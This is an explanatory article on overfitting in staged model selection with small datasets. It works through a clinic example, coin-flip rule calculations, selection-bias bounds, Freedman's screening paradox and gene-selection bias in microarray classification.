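# Overfitting in staged model selection on small datasets: why training accuracy can rise while test accuracy falls

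## Training accuracy, test accuracy and choosing a model in stages

Overfitting is the tendency of a predictive model to match the examples used to build it more closely than it matches the source of those examples. It is usually worst when there are few examples. The most familiar case is a single model with too many adjustable numbers, but much the same thing can happen when someone tries many simple models in stages and keeps the best scorer each time. The score on the examples used for choosing rises, while the score on examples kept aside may fall.

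Suppose a clinic has the records of forty patients and knows, for each, whether a treatment worked. A researcher shuffles the records, deals them into two halves of twenty, and uses only the first half to build a rule that predicts the outcome. She starts with a simple cut-off rule, tries it on every pair of measurements in the records and keeps the best pair. Next she replaces the cut-off rule with a small decision tree (a branching series of yes/no questions), because the tree scores higher. Last, she lets the tree ask more questions. After each stage she also records how the current rule does on the second half, without acting on it. The figures here are invented:

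| Stage | What she chose | Correct in first half (of 20) | Correct in second half (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which two measurements | 15 | 14 |
| 2 | Which kind of rule | 17 | 13 |
| 3 | How many questions the tree may ask | 19 | 11 |

Her rule's accuracy has risen from 75% to 95% on the first half and fallen from 70% to 55% on the second half. If the treatment worked for half the patients, 55% is not much better than tossing a coin.

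### The terms

The clinic's rule is a classifier, a procedure that takes an example's features and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "worked" or "did not work". A feature, or variable, is a recorded fact about an example. Accuracy is the fraction of examples the classifier predicts correctly. Training accuracy is accuracy on the training set, the examples used to fit or choose the model. Test accuracy is accuracy on the test set, which contains only examples that were not used for either purpose.

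Training accuracy and test accuracy are both estimates of a model's true accuracy, which is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source and can't be computed for a real problem. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a test set gives an unbiased estimate because the classifier is already fixed when it is tested on those examples. Training accuracy is not guaranteed to be unbiased, because the model depends on the same examples used to score it. In the extreme case, a classifier that memorises every training example scores 100% on them and may do no better than guessing on new ones.

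A model's parameters are the numbers that a learning procedure adjusts to fit the training examples. Its hyperparameters are the settings that someone fixes before training. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives the maximum depth of a decision tree as an example. In the clinic, the cut-off values inside the tree are parameters and the number of questions is a hyperparameter. A candidate is anything the researcher could have chosen at some stage, such as a pair of measurements, a kind of rule or a setting.

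Researchers often hold back a further group of examples, called the validation set. They fit each candidate without it, then compare the candidates on it. The clinic's researcher had no validation set, so she used the same twenty records for fitting and for choosing. If she had seen the score on the second half fall from 14 to 11 and gone back to the stage-one rule for that reason, the second half would have become a validation set. She would then have had no test set left, because the score of 14 would have helped her choose the rule.

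Holding back some of the forty examples leaves fewer for fitting, so researchers with this little data usually use cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts, or folds, fits a model on all but one fold, scores it on the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold. Five folds of the clinic's data would mean five fits on 32 records, each scored on the remaining eight. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes each record its own fold, which takes forty fits on 39 records. Both methods use all forty records for scoring, and neither scores a model on a record used to fit it.

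### Selecting is also fitting

*Model Selection* (Guyon, Saffari and colleagues, 2010) describes fitting a model and selecting one as two levels of the same activity. At the first level, a procedure adjusts parameters to data. At the second, a person or another procedure adjusts hyperparameters to data. The paper counts the choice of features and of learning algorithm as hyperparameters. On this reading, all three of the clinic's decisions belong to the second level.

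Guyon and colleagues argue that separating the levels may reduce overfitting, though not eliminate it, because a model has less freedom when its hyperparameters are held fixed than when everything is adjusted at once. In the clinic, however, both levels used the same twenty records. A tree with no limit on its number of questions can sort twenty distinct records perfectly, so selecting by training score will always favour more questions, whether or not the tree has learned anything about the treatment.

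The reason selection behaves like fitting takes one line of algebra. Lecture notes from a data analysis course, Carnegie Mellon University's *Evaluating Statistical Models* (2011), set it out in terms of error; in terms of accuracy it reads

score of candidate *i* = true accuracy of candidate *i* + sampling error of candidate *i*.

The sampling error comes from having a finite set of examples. For a candidate chosen in advance, it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But the researcher sees only the sum of true accuracy and sampling error, and the candidate with the largest sum tends to be good, lucky or both. So the winner's sampling error is, on average, above zero. That excess is the selection bias, and it can grow large when there are many candidates and few examples. Staged selection makes several successive decisions, each keeping the best scorer on the same data, so every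 stage is another chance to choose a candidate partly because it was lucky.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, conclude that an unbiased performance estimate requires treating model selection as part of fitting and repeating it each time a model is fitted to a new sample. Using a validation set does not remove this requirement by itself. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain that choosing the value of a single setting because it gives the best test score fits that setting to the test set.

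The Edinburgh notes also explain why "overfitting" is hard to define. They quote Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, under which a model overfits if some alternative does worse on the training data but better on new data. According to the notes, almost every model anyone fits would meet this definition. That criticism seems right in general, but the definition is more useful for staged selection, where the alternative is a particular model that the researcher has already built and discarded. The clinic's final tree overfits in this sense if its true accuracy is lower than that of the stage-one rule.

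The gap between training and test accuracy is a less reliable basis for choosing a model. A model with 95% training accuracy and 70% true accuracy predicts better than one with 66% training accuracy and 65% true accuracy, even though its gap is 25 points rather than 1.

### Three things a fall can mean

The clinic's test score fell from 14 to 11, possibly because the final tree has lower true accuracy than the stage-one rule. The Carnegie Mellon notes contain an example of such a fall, with curves and squared error in place of classes and accuracy. The example uses twenty points from a parabola with random noise added, and fits polynomials of every degree from 0 (a flat line) to 9. Error on the twenty points cannot rise as the degree increases, because every polynomial of one degree is also a special case of the next. Error on twenty thousand fresh points is lowest for the parabola, and the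 higher-degree curves do much worse, even though they fit the original points better. Their extra flexibility let them match the noise in those points. With so many fresh points, bad luck in the test data is not a serious explanation for the difference.

The true accuracy may also have stayed the same, with the fall in test accuracy due to chance in a small test set. For example, the stage-one rule and the final tree might both have a true accuracy of 62%, with the first measured a little too high and the last a little too low. In that case the model hasn't got worse, but the researcher has gained nothing from two stages of work, and her 95% accuracy figure is still badly misleading.

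Finally, the split itself may have pushed the two scores in opposite directions. If a rule written before anyone saw the data is right on 26 of the forty records, and 16 of those 26 fall in the training half, only 10 are left for the test half. If the researcher compares several such rules, each right on 26 records in total, the one with the highest training score necessarily has the lowest test score. This depends on the total being fixed, as it is within one batch of forty. Over many fresh batches, the two halves are independent draws and the effect averages out. Unequal class proportions in the two halves can likewise raise many candidates' scores on one half and lower them on the other.

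More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A large new sample from the same source would separate a true fall in accuracy from the other explanations, because only a true fall would persist there. The clinic has no such sample, so it must ask how much it can conclude from a score on twenty records.

### How noisy is a test accuracy?

If a fixed classifier has true accuracy *p*, each test prediction is like a toss of a coin that lands "correct" with probability *p*. The number correct out of *n* then has variance *np*(1 − *p*), and dividing by *n* gives the standard error of the accuracy, its typical distance from the true value:

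standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is about 11 percentage points for 20 examples, 8 for 40 and 5 for 100. Halving it takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to one point takes 2,500. For the clinic, the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 50% to 90% around the first reading of 70%, and from about 33% to 77% around the last reading of 55%. These intervals are only approximate with so few examples.

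Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2019) measured this spread on real data in *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*. They trained one classifier on brain scans from 1,254 people to tell patients with major depression from healthy controls. Its accuracy was about 61%. Without retraining it, they scored it on a thousand random test sets of each size, drawn from the same pool of 300 other people. On test sets of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On test sets of 100, it ranged from 51% to 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both standard deviations are close to the formula's values, though the second is slightly lower, probably because sets of 100 from a pool of 300 share many members. Although the classifier was only about 61% accurate, it scored 70% or better on 30% of the test sets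 of 20.

A small training set adds a different kind of variation, because the model depends on which examples it was trained on. Flint and colleagues also trained classifiers on different samples of 20 people and tested each on 300 others. Accuracy ranged from 32% to 69%, with a standard deviation of 7 points, which is more than a test set of 300 would produce by itself. So two researchers using the same procedure on different samples of 20 people can get models with different true accuracy, even before either has selected anything.

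Cross-validation scores also vary widely on small samples. When Flint and colleagues ran leave-one-out cross-validation on whole samples of 20, the scores ranged from 10% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) puts the error bars of cross-validation in brain imaging at around ±10 points for 100 examples, and adds that the standard error computed across folds strongly understates them.

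### Comparing two models on the same examples

The intervals above lose information by treating each score separately, because the stage-one rule and the final tree were scored on the same twenty records. Only the records where exactly one of them was right help show which is more accurate.

Suppose the final tree got three records wrong that the stage-one rule had got right, and corrected none of the rule's errors. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all three going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the sign test, usually called the exact McNemar test when it is used to compare classifiers. Equally good models that disagreed on three records would produce a split this lopsided a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a true fall in accuracy.

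The same net loss can be even weaker evidence. With five losses and two gains, the score also drops from 14 to 11, but the probability is 0.45. Raschka gives an example with a much larger test set, where two models score 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 examples. If the models disagree on 12 examples and the better one is right on 11 of them, the approximate form of McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.004. If they disagree on 40 and the better one is right on 25, the accuracies are the same but the probability is 0.11.

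*Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017), a paper on programs that match concepts between vocabularies, recommends the approximate form of McNemar's test only when there are at least 25 disagreements, and the exact version below that. Dietterich found in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that McNemar's was the only test he examined with an acceptable rate of false alarms when a researcher can run the learning algorithm only once.

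A non-significant result on twenty records is also weak evidence that accuracy has not fallen. With no gains, the final tree would need six losses to bring the probability under the conventional 0.05. Suppose its true accuracy had dropped by 15 points in the pattern easiest to detect, losing 15% of all cases and gaining none. A test set of twenty would show six or more losses only about 7% of the time, compared with about 78% for a test set of fifty.

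Real comparisons are mostly harder, because a new model usually corrects some of the old model's errors while making new ones. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), McNemar's test has only about a 25% chance of detecting the assumed difference between two models with 500 test examples, and a nearly 80% chance with 2,000. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2012) estimates that testing one good but imperfect classifier usually takes 75 to 100 examples, and that showing one classifier to be better than another often takes hundreds. Many studies have far fewer. In the systematic review *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, most of the studies had fewer than 100 participants in total, and the smallest had between 6 and 22.

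## A worked example: one useful rule against a hundred worthless ones

The clinic's researcher changed several things at once, so her falling test score has several possible explanations. In a simpler example, selection is the only thing that can go wrong. Suppose a researcher has 20 training examples and a rule with a true accuracy of 70%, which she wrote before seeing them. She then tries more rules, each of which predicts by tossing a coin and so has a true accuracy of 50%, whatever the class proportions. These rules are independent of one another and of the first rule. She scores them one at a time on the same 20 examples and replaces her current rule only when a new one gets more of them right. None of the rules has any parameters to fit.

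| Coin-flip rules added | Expected training accuracy of the chosen rule | Its expected accuracy on new data | Chance that a coin-flip rule has replaced the useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 64% | 32% |
| 100 | 79% | 57% | 66% |

"Expected" means the average over many repeats of the exercise, each with a fresh sample of 20. Adding the 100 rules raises training accuracy by 9 points and lowers accuracy on new data by 13, even though no individual rule gets better or worse.

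### Deriving the figures

The number of correct predictions from one coin-flip rule follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* correct out of 20 is C(20, *k*) / 2²⁰, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* examples from 20. The chance of 15 or more correct is the sum of these values from *k* = 15 to *k* = 20, which is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or 2.07% (about 1 in 48).

With a hundred of them, a score of 15 is nothing special. All hundred stay at 14 or below with probability 0.9793¹⁰⁰ = 0.124, so at least one reaches 15 in about 88% of repeats. In general, if F(*s*) is the chance that one coin-flip rule scores *s* or less, the best of *M* independent ones scores *s* or less with probability F(*s*)^*M*. The average best score then follows from a standard identity for whole-number scores:

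expected best score = sum over *s* from 0 to 19 of [1 − F(*s*)^*M*].

For *M* = 100, the terms for *s* = 0 to 12 are practically 1 and contribute 13. The next six are 0.997, 0.876, 0.447, 0.121, 0.020 and 0.002, and the last is negligible. The total is 15.46 correct out of 20, or 77%, from rules with no predictive value.

The useful rule also has a noisy score, which averages 14. It keeps its place if no coin-flip rule beats whatever score it happens to get:

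| Score of the useful rule | Chance of that score | Chance that none of 100 coin-flip rules beats it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or less | 39.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 14 | 19.2% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| 15 | 17.9% | 55.3% | 9.9% |
| 16 | 13.0% | 87.9% | 11.5% |
| 17 | 7.2% | 98.0% | 7.0% |
| 18 or more | 3.5% | 99.8% | 3.5% |

The products add up to 34.3%, so the procedure selects a coin-flip rule in the other 65.7% of repeats. Expected accuracy on new data is 0.343 × 70% + 0.657 × 50% = 57%. With ten coin-flip rules, the same calculation gives the useful rule a 68% chance of being selected and an expected accuracy of 64%.

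For the training column, the final score is the larger of the useful rule's score and the best coin-flip score. G(*s*) is the chance that the useful rule scores *s* or less. Replacing F(*s*)^*M* with G(*s*) × F(*s*)^*M* in the sum above gives an average of 14.69 correct for ten added rules and 15.79 for a hundred. These averages are the 73% and 79% in the first table.

### Inflated scores and displaced rules

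Training accuracy rises because the highest of many noisy scores overstates the selected rule's true accuracy. Accuracy on new data falls because selection sometimes picks a worthless rule over the useful one. Training accuracy is inflated even when the useful rule is selected. In those repeats, its training score averages 80%, because it usually needs a lucky score to beat a hundred worthless rules. In the repeats where a worthless rule is selected, that rule's training score averages 78%. A researcher who sees a training accuracy of about 79% therefore has almost no way to tell whether the selected rule is right 70% of the time or half the time.

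Without the useful rule, selection inflates training accuracy but leaves true accuracy unchanged. The best of 1, 10 and 100 coin-flip rules has an expected training accuracy of 50%, 67% and 77% respectively, but its accuracy on new data is always 50%. With a hundred rules, the selection bias is 27 points, larger than before. True accuracy can fall only if the procedure passes over a better candidate. Likewise, if some candidates are real improvements, selection can raise true accuracy while still exaggerating it.

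The size of the fall depends on how ties are broken and, much more, on sample size. If ties went to the new rule, the chance that one of the hundred coin-flip rules displaces the useful one would be 81% instead of 66%, because ties are common when there are only 21 possible scores. With 100 training examples instead of 20, that chance would fall from 66% to about 6%, and expected accuracy on new data would be about 69%.

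The researcher could also require a bigger lead. If a new rule had to beat the current one by at least three examples, the chance of the current rule being replaced would drop from 66% to 31%. This sometimes means keeping a rule that does not have the best score. *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* proposes a general method for doing this. It argues that a candidate with a higher validation error can be a better choice than the one with the lowest when there are many candidates and the validation data are noisy. The paper's algorithm for picking such a candidate consistently beat the usual choice in experiments, though only in one domain.

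Requiring a new rule to beat the first by a margin also excludes new rules that really are slightly better. The requirement makes sense here because the researcher had a reason, independent of the 20 examples, to trust her first rule. Minimum description length has a similar effect because it penalizes a rule by the number of bits needed to specify which rule was chosen.

### Selection-induced bias

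Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, describe the general case. Like the Carnegie Mellon notes, they split a score into true performance and error, and they name two consequences of choosing the candidate with the highest estimate. "Overfitting in model selection" means choosing a candidate whose true performance is below the best available because the estimates were noisy. In the worked example, this happens when a worthless rule is chosen over the useful one. "Selection induced bias" is their term for selection bias, which appears in the example as the inflated training score.

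A score can be unbiased for every candidate and still be a poor tool for choosing among them. Piironen and Vehtari point out that selection only needs the scores to put candidates in roughly the right order. If every rule's score were ten points too low, the ranking would still be perfect, but a lot of noise may put the rules in the wrong order even when the scores are unbiased.

Piironen and Vehtari's main simulation shows both effects in a less artificial setting. Each simulated dataset had 100 variables, of which 15 influenced the outcome. A forward search started with no variables and repeatedly added the one that most improved the ten-fold cross-validation score. They ran the search on 50 datasets at each of three sizes (100, 200 and 400 examples) and tested every model along the way on 1,000 new examples. Their score was the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the observed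 outcome, a finer measure than accuracy.

With 100 examples, the cross-validation score rose far above the score on fresh examples, and the search chose models that predicted about as badly as one with no variables, or worse. The gap narrowed as the datasets grew but remained visible at 400 examples. On average, it almost vanished for the model with no variables and the model with all 100, which involve no selection because there is only one model of each size. This is good evidence that selection caused the gap and that cross-validation itself was working as intended. Averaging the predictions of many candidate models, weighted by each model's probability given the data, did better on average than any method that picked one.

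McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, examine how the bias grows with the number of candidates by approximating the expected maximum of *K* independent, normally distributed scores with the same mean. They use a cautious version of the approximation, which places the maximum Φ⁻¹((*K* − 0.5) / *K*) standard deviations above that mean, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. This gives 0.7 standard deviations for two candidates, 1.6 for ten, 2.6 for a hundred and 3.3 for a thousand. Most of the bias therefore comes from the first few candidates, and each tenfold increase after that adds less. For the coin-flip rules, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 correct answers, the formula gives 15.8 out of 20 for the best of a hundred, slightly above the exact figure of 15.46.

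McLatchie and Vehtari also give an example of bias with hardly any loss. They compared a model with no predictors against up to 99 models with one predictor each, using 100 data points. Only one predictor had any real effect, and they varied its strength. The selected model's cross-validation score became more optimistic as they added candidates, but the loss from choosing the wrong model was negligible at every strength. This is probably because the search missed the real predictor only when it was too weak to improve predictions much.

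They conclude that the bias is usually negligible when there are only two candidates, when one candidate is much better than the rest, or when regularisation is strong enough. Successive decisions are more worrying because the bias is likely to add up over the steps of a forward search.

### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

The binomial calculation needs to know every rule's true accuracy, which nobody does in practice. A cruder calculation works without that knowledge. For one candidate chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value) puts the chance that its score on *n* examples exceeds its true accuracy by *e* or more at no more than exp(−2*ne*²). For *M* candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most the sum of the separate chances, *M* × exp(−2*ne*²). This step is called the union bound.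 Setting the sum equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *e* gives the guarantee: with probability at least 1 − *d*, no candidate's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than

√( ln(*M*/*d*) / (2*n*) ).

The guarantee also covers the winner, however the researcher picked it, because the winner is one of the *M* candidates. For *M* = 100 and *d* = 0.05, the margin is about 44 points at *n* = 20 and 4.4 points at *n* = 2,000. A margin of 44 points is useless, since a winner with 79% training accuracy might have a true accuracy of 35%. At 2,000 examples, no coin-flip rule is likely to score above 54.4%, well short of a rule that scores around 70%.

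The guarantee is pessimistic even for coin-flip rules. With probability 98%, the best of a hundred scores at most 17 out of 20, or 35 points above its true accuracy, while the guarantee allows a margin of 44 points. The formula still shows how the margin depends on the number of candidates and on *n*. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 at *n* = 20 widens the margin only from 44 points to 55. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, as the standard error is.

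### How stages multiply the candidates

In the worked example, the researcher could have listed all 101 rules before she saw any data. Trying them in sequence makes no difference, because the coin-flip rules would have been the same whatever the earlier scores were. For the clinic's researcher, however, the measurements she chose at stage one determined which trees she built at stage two, so a different sample of patients could have led her to models she never scored.

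Suppose she chooses among 10 pairs of measurements, then 5 kinds of rule, then 4 settings. She looks at no more than 19 scores, but she could have ended up with any of 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations, and *M* has to count all of them. Langford and Blum, in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, turn this into a bound for any procedure that makes a series of choices. They treat *d* as a supply of allowed error and split it equally among the options at the first stage. Each option splits its share equally among the options that follow it, and so on to the last stage. Each final combination here receives *d*/200, and the margin becomes

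√( (ln(1/*d*) + ln 10 + ln 5 + ln 4) / (2*n*) ).

The stage sizes multiply, so their logarithms add. At *n* = 20 and *d* = 0.05, the margin is 46 points, compared with 39 for 19 candidates fixed in advance. The extra stages therefore widen the margin, but by much less than the jump from 19 to 200 candidates might suggest.

Langford and Blum's bound uses only the sizes of the choice sets along the path the procedure took, so a search that stops early or reaches a stage with few options gets a smaller margin. However, the tree of possible choices must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A researcher who invents a new kind of rule because the old ones scored badly can't say afterwards how many other kinds she might have invented.

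*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a worst-case count of candidates for an analyst whose next move depends only on the scores so far. A score on *n* examples can take only *n* + 1 values, so she can react to each score in at most *n* + 1 ways. Over *k* rounds, that allows up to (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) different candidates, or 9,261 with 20 examples and four rounds. The resulting margin grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), compared with √(ln *k*/*n*) for candidates fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues note that a simple strategy of selectively combining earlier models can produce a bias of about that size, so the worst case can happen, though most people who tune models are not trying to cause it.

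### Why similar candidates count for fewer

Real candidates are rarely as independent as coin tosses. If the hundred coin-flip rules were ten distinct rules, each repeated ten times, there would be only ten independent chances to displace the useful rule by luck. The probability of displacing it would be 32%, as in the second row of the first table, instead of 66%. The union bound for *M* = 100 would still hold, but it would be wider than necessary because it would count each distinct rule ten times.

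Near-copies have the same effect, but more weakly. Two trees that differ in one question give the same prediction for most patients, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If a sample contains many easy cases, both trees look better than they are, but neither gains an advantage over the other.

Mania and colleagues measured this kind of similarity in 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, classifiers with the same accuracies would have matched on 62%. A refined union bound that accounts for this similarity allows about four times as many models for the same guarantee. Because the margin depends on *M* only through its logarithm, a factor of four changes it only slightly.

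Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found a larger effect when they measured the bias directly. They discovered that their program, which automatically tries many models and settings on a dataset, was scoring every candidate on the test examples and reporting the best score. When they logged all the scores, the selection bias grew with the number of candidates, as expected, but reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of an estimate that treated the candidates' errors as independent. They attribute the difference to the shared test examples, which cancelled most of the noise between candidates.

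The bias was also small in absolute terms because the datasets were large, with a median of 27,901 examples in the full collection. It still affected the comparison with rival programs, since even a quarter of a point can decide which program comes first when their scores are almost the same. After Zhang and Zhao corrected their protocol, their program's share of wins on the datasets they re-ran fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attributed 4.8 points of that fall to the selection rule and most of the rest to the extra computing time their program had been using.

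## Choosing variables first and fitting second: random regressions and gene data

The coin-flip rules had no parameters, so the researcher could overfit only by choosing among them. Real projects usually involve both choosing and fitting. Often the researcher starts by screening, which means keeping only the variables that seem related to the outcome, and then fits a model to them using the same examples. With many variables and few examples, this can produce a convincing model from pure noise.

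### Freedman's experiment

For his 1983 paper *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*, the statistician David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as variables, then fitted a linear regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the variables. He kept only the variables with a p-value below 0.25 and fitted a second regression to the same 100 rows. A variable's p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variable had no effect. None of the variables had any effect, so a sound analysis should show none in either regression.

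Freedman ran the experiment ten times, and Alexej (2017) ran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*. The full regressions had an average R-squared of 0.50, meaning they accounted for half the variation in the outcome on the rows used to fit them. The refits averaged 0.31. The F test, which tests whether a regression's variables jointly explain more than noise would, gave an average p-value of 0.50 for the full regressions, as it should for noise, and 0.011 for the refits.

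Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) also reports 1,000 runs, with an R-squared of about 0.5 for the full regressions and about 0.37 for the refits. It isn't clear why the two sets of refits differ, but both fit far better than they should.

A lecture notebook, OSE Data Science's *Regression estimators of causal effects*, prints one run in full:

| | All 50 variables | Refit after screening |
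|---|---|---|
| Variables in the regression | 50 | 19 |
| R-squared | 0.545 | 0.402 |
| Adjusted R-squared | 0.081 | 0.260 |
| p-value of the F test | 0.286 | 0.0006 |
| Variables with p below 0.05 | 3 | 6 |

This run was a little unlucky, since 19 of the 50 noise variables passed the screening and a 25% threshold lets through 12 or 13 on average. Adjusted R-squared tripled after screening, even though it is supposed to correct for the number of variables. Its formula includes only the 19 variables in the refit, not the 31 that the screening had tried and dropped.

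### Why noise explains half the variation

Suppose a researcher has *n* examples and adds noise variables to a regression one at a time. When she reaches *n* − 1 variables, the regression has as many adjustable numbers as there are examples (one weight per variable, plus a constant), so it fits every example exactly and R-squared is 1. No noise variable has an advantage over any other, so each adds the same amount on average, which must be 1/(*n* − 1). With *k* noise variables,

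expected R-squared = *k* / (*n* − 1).

For Freedman's design this is 50/99, or 0.505. *Linear Model and Extensions* derives the same result from the exact distribution of R-squared, writing it as (*p* − 1)/(*n* − 1) because its *p* also counts the constant. The textbook's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 here, so an R-squared of 0.545 is ordinary for pure noise. The expected R-squared depends on the ratio of variables to examples, so ten noise variables would account for about 10% of the variation in 100 examples but more than half in 20.

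On new rows, the full regression's average squared error is about twice that of always predicting the mean, because the 50 estimated weights add about as much error as the outcome's own variation. By a rough calculation, the refit's error is only about a third higher than that of predicting the mean. In this experiment, screening gives better predictions than keeping all 50 variables because it removes most of the useless ones. The harm is that the refit appears to show a real relationship, whereas the F test on the full regression correctly gave no evidence of one.

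### Why the refit looks significant

The F statistic compares the variation explained per variable with the variation left over per spare example:

F = (R-squared / *k*) / ((1 − R-squared) / (*n* − *k* − 1)).

Pure noise gives an F statistic near 1. In the printed run, the full regression has F = (0.545/50) / (0.455/49), or 1.18, and the refit has F = (0.402/19) / (0.598/80), or 2.83. Screening removed 62% of the variables but only 26% of the R-squared, because it removed the variables that happened to fit worst. The refit's p-value of 0.0006 is wrong because its calculation assumes the 19 variables were chosen before anyone saw the data, when in fact they were picked from 50 because they fitted these rows.

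The p-values of individual variables are misleading for a similar reason. Among noise variables that pass a 25% threshold, a fifth should also pass a 5% threshold, so about four of the 19 would look significant even if refitting changed nothing. But refitting also reduced the standard errors of the 19 weights by about 30%, and one variable's p-value fell from 0.175 to 0.008. Most of the reduction in standard errors is legitimate. When a variable shares a regression with 49 other noise variables, they can account for about half of its variation by chance, which doubles the variance of its weight, according to a formula in *Linear Model and Extensions*. With 18 others, the variance rises by only about a fifth. The rest of the reduction comes from underestimating the noise in the outcome, because the regression uses the selected variables to fit some of that noise.

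Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured how much choosing variables before fitting distorts confidence intervals. They generated datasets of 40 rows and 20 noise variables, and used stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their p-values, with a threshold of 0.15. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the intervals for the variables that stepwise selection kept contained it only 41.9% of the time. With a threshold of 0.05 the figure would be 0%, because a noise variable can stay in the model only if its interval excludes zero, which is the true value.

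Screening also distorts the estimated effects of variables that do matter. In another simulation, Lukacs and colleagues included one variable with a true weight of 0.05, too weak to detect reliably in 40 rows. When stepwise selection kept it, the estimated weight averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because the variable was more likely to be selected when chance had exaggerated its effect.

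Lukacs and colleagues think the problem is picking a single best model from a small sample and drawing conclusions from it alone, rather than stepwise selection in particular. They instead fit every possible combination of variables (1,048,576 models for 20 variables) and average each variable's weight across the models, giving better-scoring models more influence and counting the weight as zero in models that omit the variable. This brought the intervals' coverage back to about 95%. Piironen and Vehtari similarly found that averaging many models predicted better than picking one.

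Splitting the data takes less computation. Stanford University's course notes *Data snooping* first show that about half of the 95% intervals miss the true value when variables are selected from noise. The notes then use a random 60% of the rows to choose variables and the remaining 40% to compute intervals and p-values. Those p-values are valid because the rows used to compute them did not influence the choice. However, both steps have fewer rows, which is a serious drawback if the full dataset has only 40 rows.

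Freedman concluded that uncritical use of standard methods, with many unrelated variables, yields "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". Testing his refitted models on a fresh table of random numbers would have immediately shown that this power was spurious. Cross-validation can provide the same check without new data, but not if the variables are screened before the data are split.

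### How a held-out patient influences the choice of genes

A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Around 2000, researchers began using these measurements to classify tumours, usually with fewer than 100 samples. Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, warned that many genes can appear to differ between two classes even if they all vary at random. With 2,000 such genes and a 5% significance threshold, about 100 would appear to differ.

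Many studies chose their genes using every sample and then cross-validated a classifier built on those genes. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a later paper on gene selection, calls this the most severe form of selection bias in the field. It credits that description to Simon and colleagues and to Ambroise and McLachlan's *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (2002).

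The mistake is easy to miss because each classifier is fitted without the patient it is tested on. Suppose there are 20 patients and 2,000 genes, and each gene reads "high" or "low" at random. A researcher looks for the one gene whose reading best matches the diagnosis, with "high" meaning ill. The best gene usually matches 17 or 18 of the 20 diagnoses, by the best-of-*M* formula used for the coin-flip rules. If it matches 17, and she runs leave-one-out cross-validation by predicting each held-out patient's diagnosis from that gene's reading, she gets 17 of the 20 right. She reports an accuracy of 85%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

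If she had ranked the genes without the first patient she holds out, about four genes on average would have matched exactly 16 of the other 19 patients. When the first patient is added, about half of these genes match that patient too and move up to 17, while the others stay at 16. Picking the top scorer on all 20 patients therefore favours genes that happen to be right about the first patient. When she later uses this patient as a test case, the chosen gene is more likely to be right than it would be for a new patient. The same is true of every other patient she holds out.

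Now suppose she chooses a new gene for each held-out patient, using only the other 19. The held-out patient's reading had no part in the choice, so it matches the diagnosis with probability one half, and the cross-validated accuracy averages 50%. A real classifier would combine several genes and refit their weights on the 19 patients in each fold. But if the genes were chosen using all 20 patients, refitting the weights cannot remove the held-out patient's influence on which genes are in the model.

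### The size of the bias in cancer data

Ambroise and McLachlan measured the bias on two well-known datasets. The colon data contain 62 tissue samples (40 tumours and 22 normal) with measurements of 2,000 genes. The leukaemia data contain 72 samples of two types of leukaemia, with measurements of 7,129 genes. They built one classifier using Fisher's linear discriminant, which applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the gene readings. They chose the genes by forward selection, adding at each step the gene that gave the best leave-one-out score. They then estimated the classifier's accuracy again by ten-fold cross-validation, repeating the gene search inside every fold.

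They also ran a check on data with no signal, randomly shuffling the tumour and normal labels of the colon samples 20 times so that the genes could not predict the labels. For this check they used a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, and backward elimination, which starts with all the genes and discards those with the least weight.

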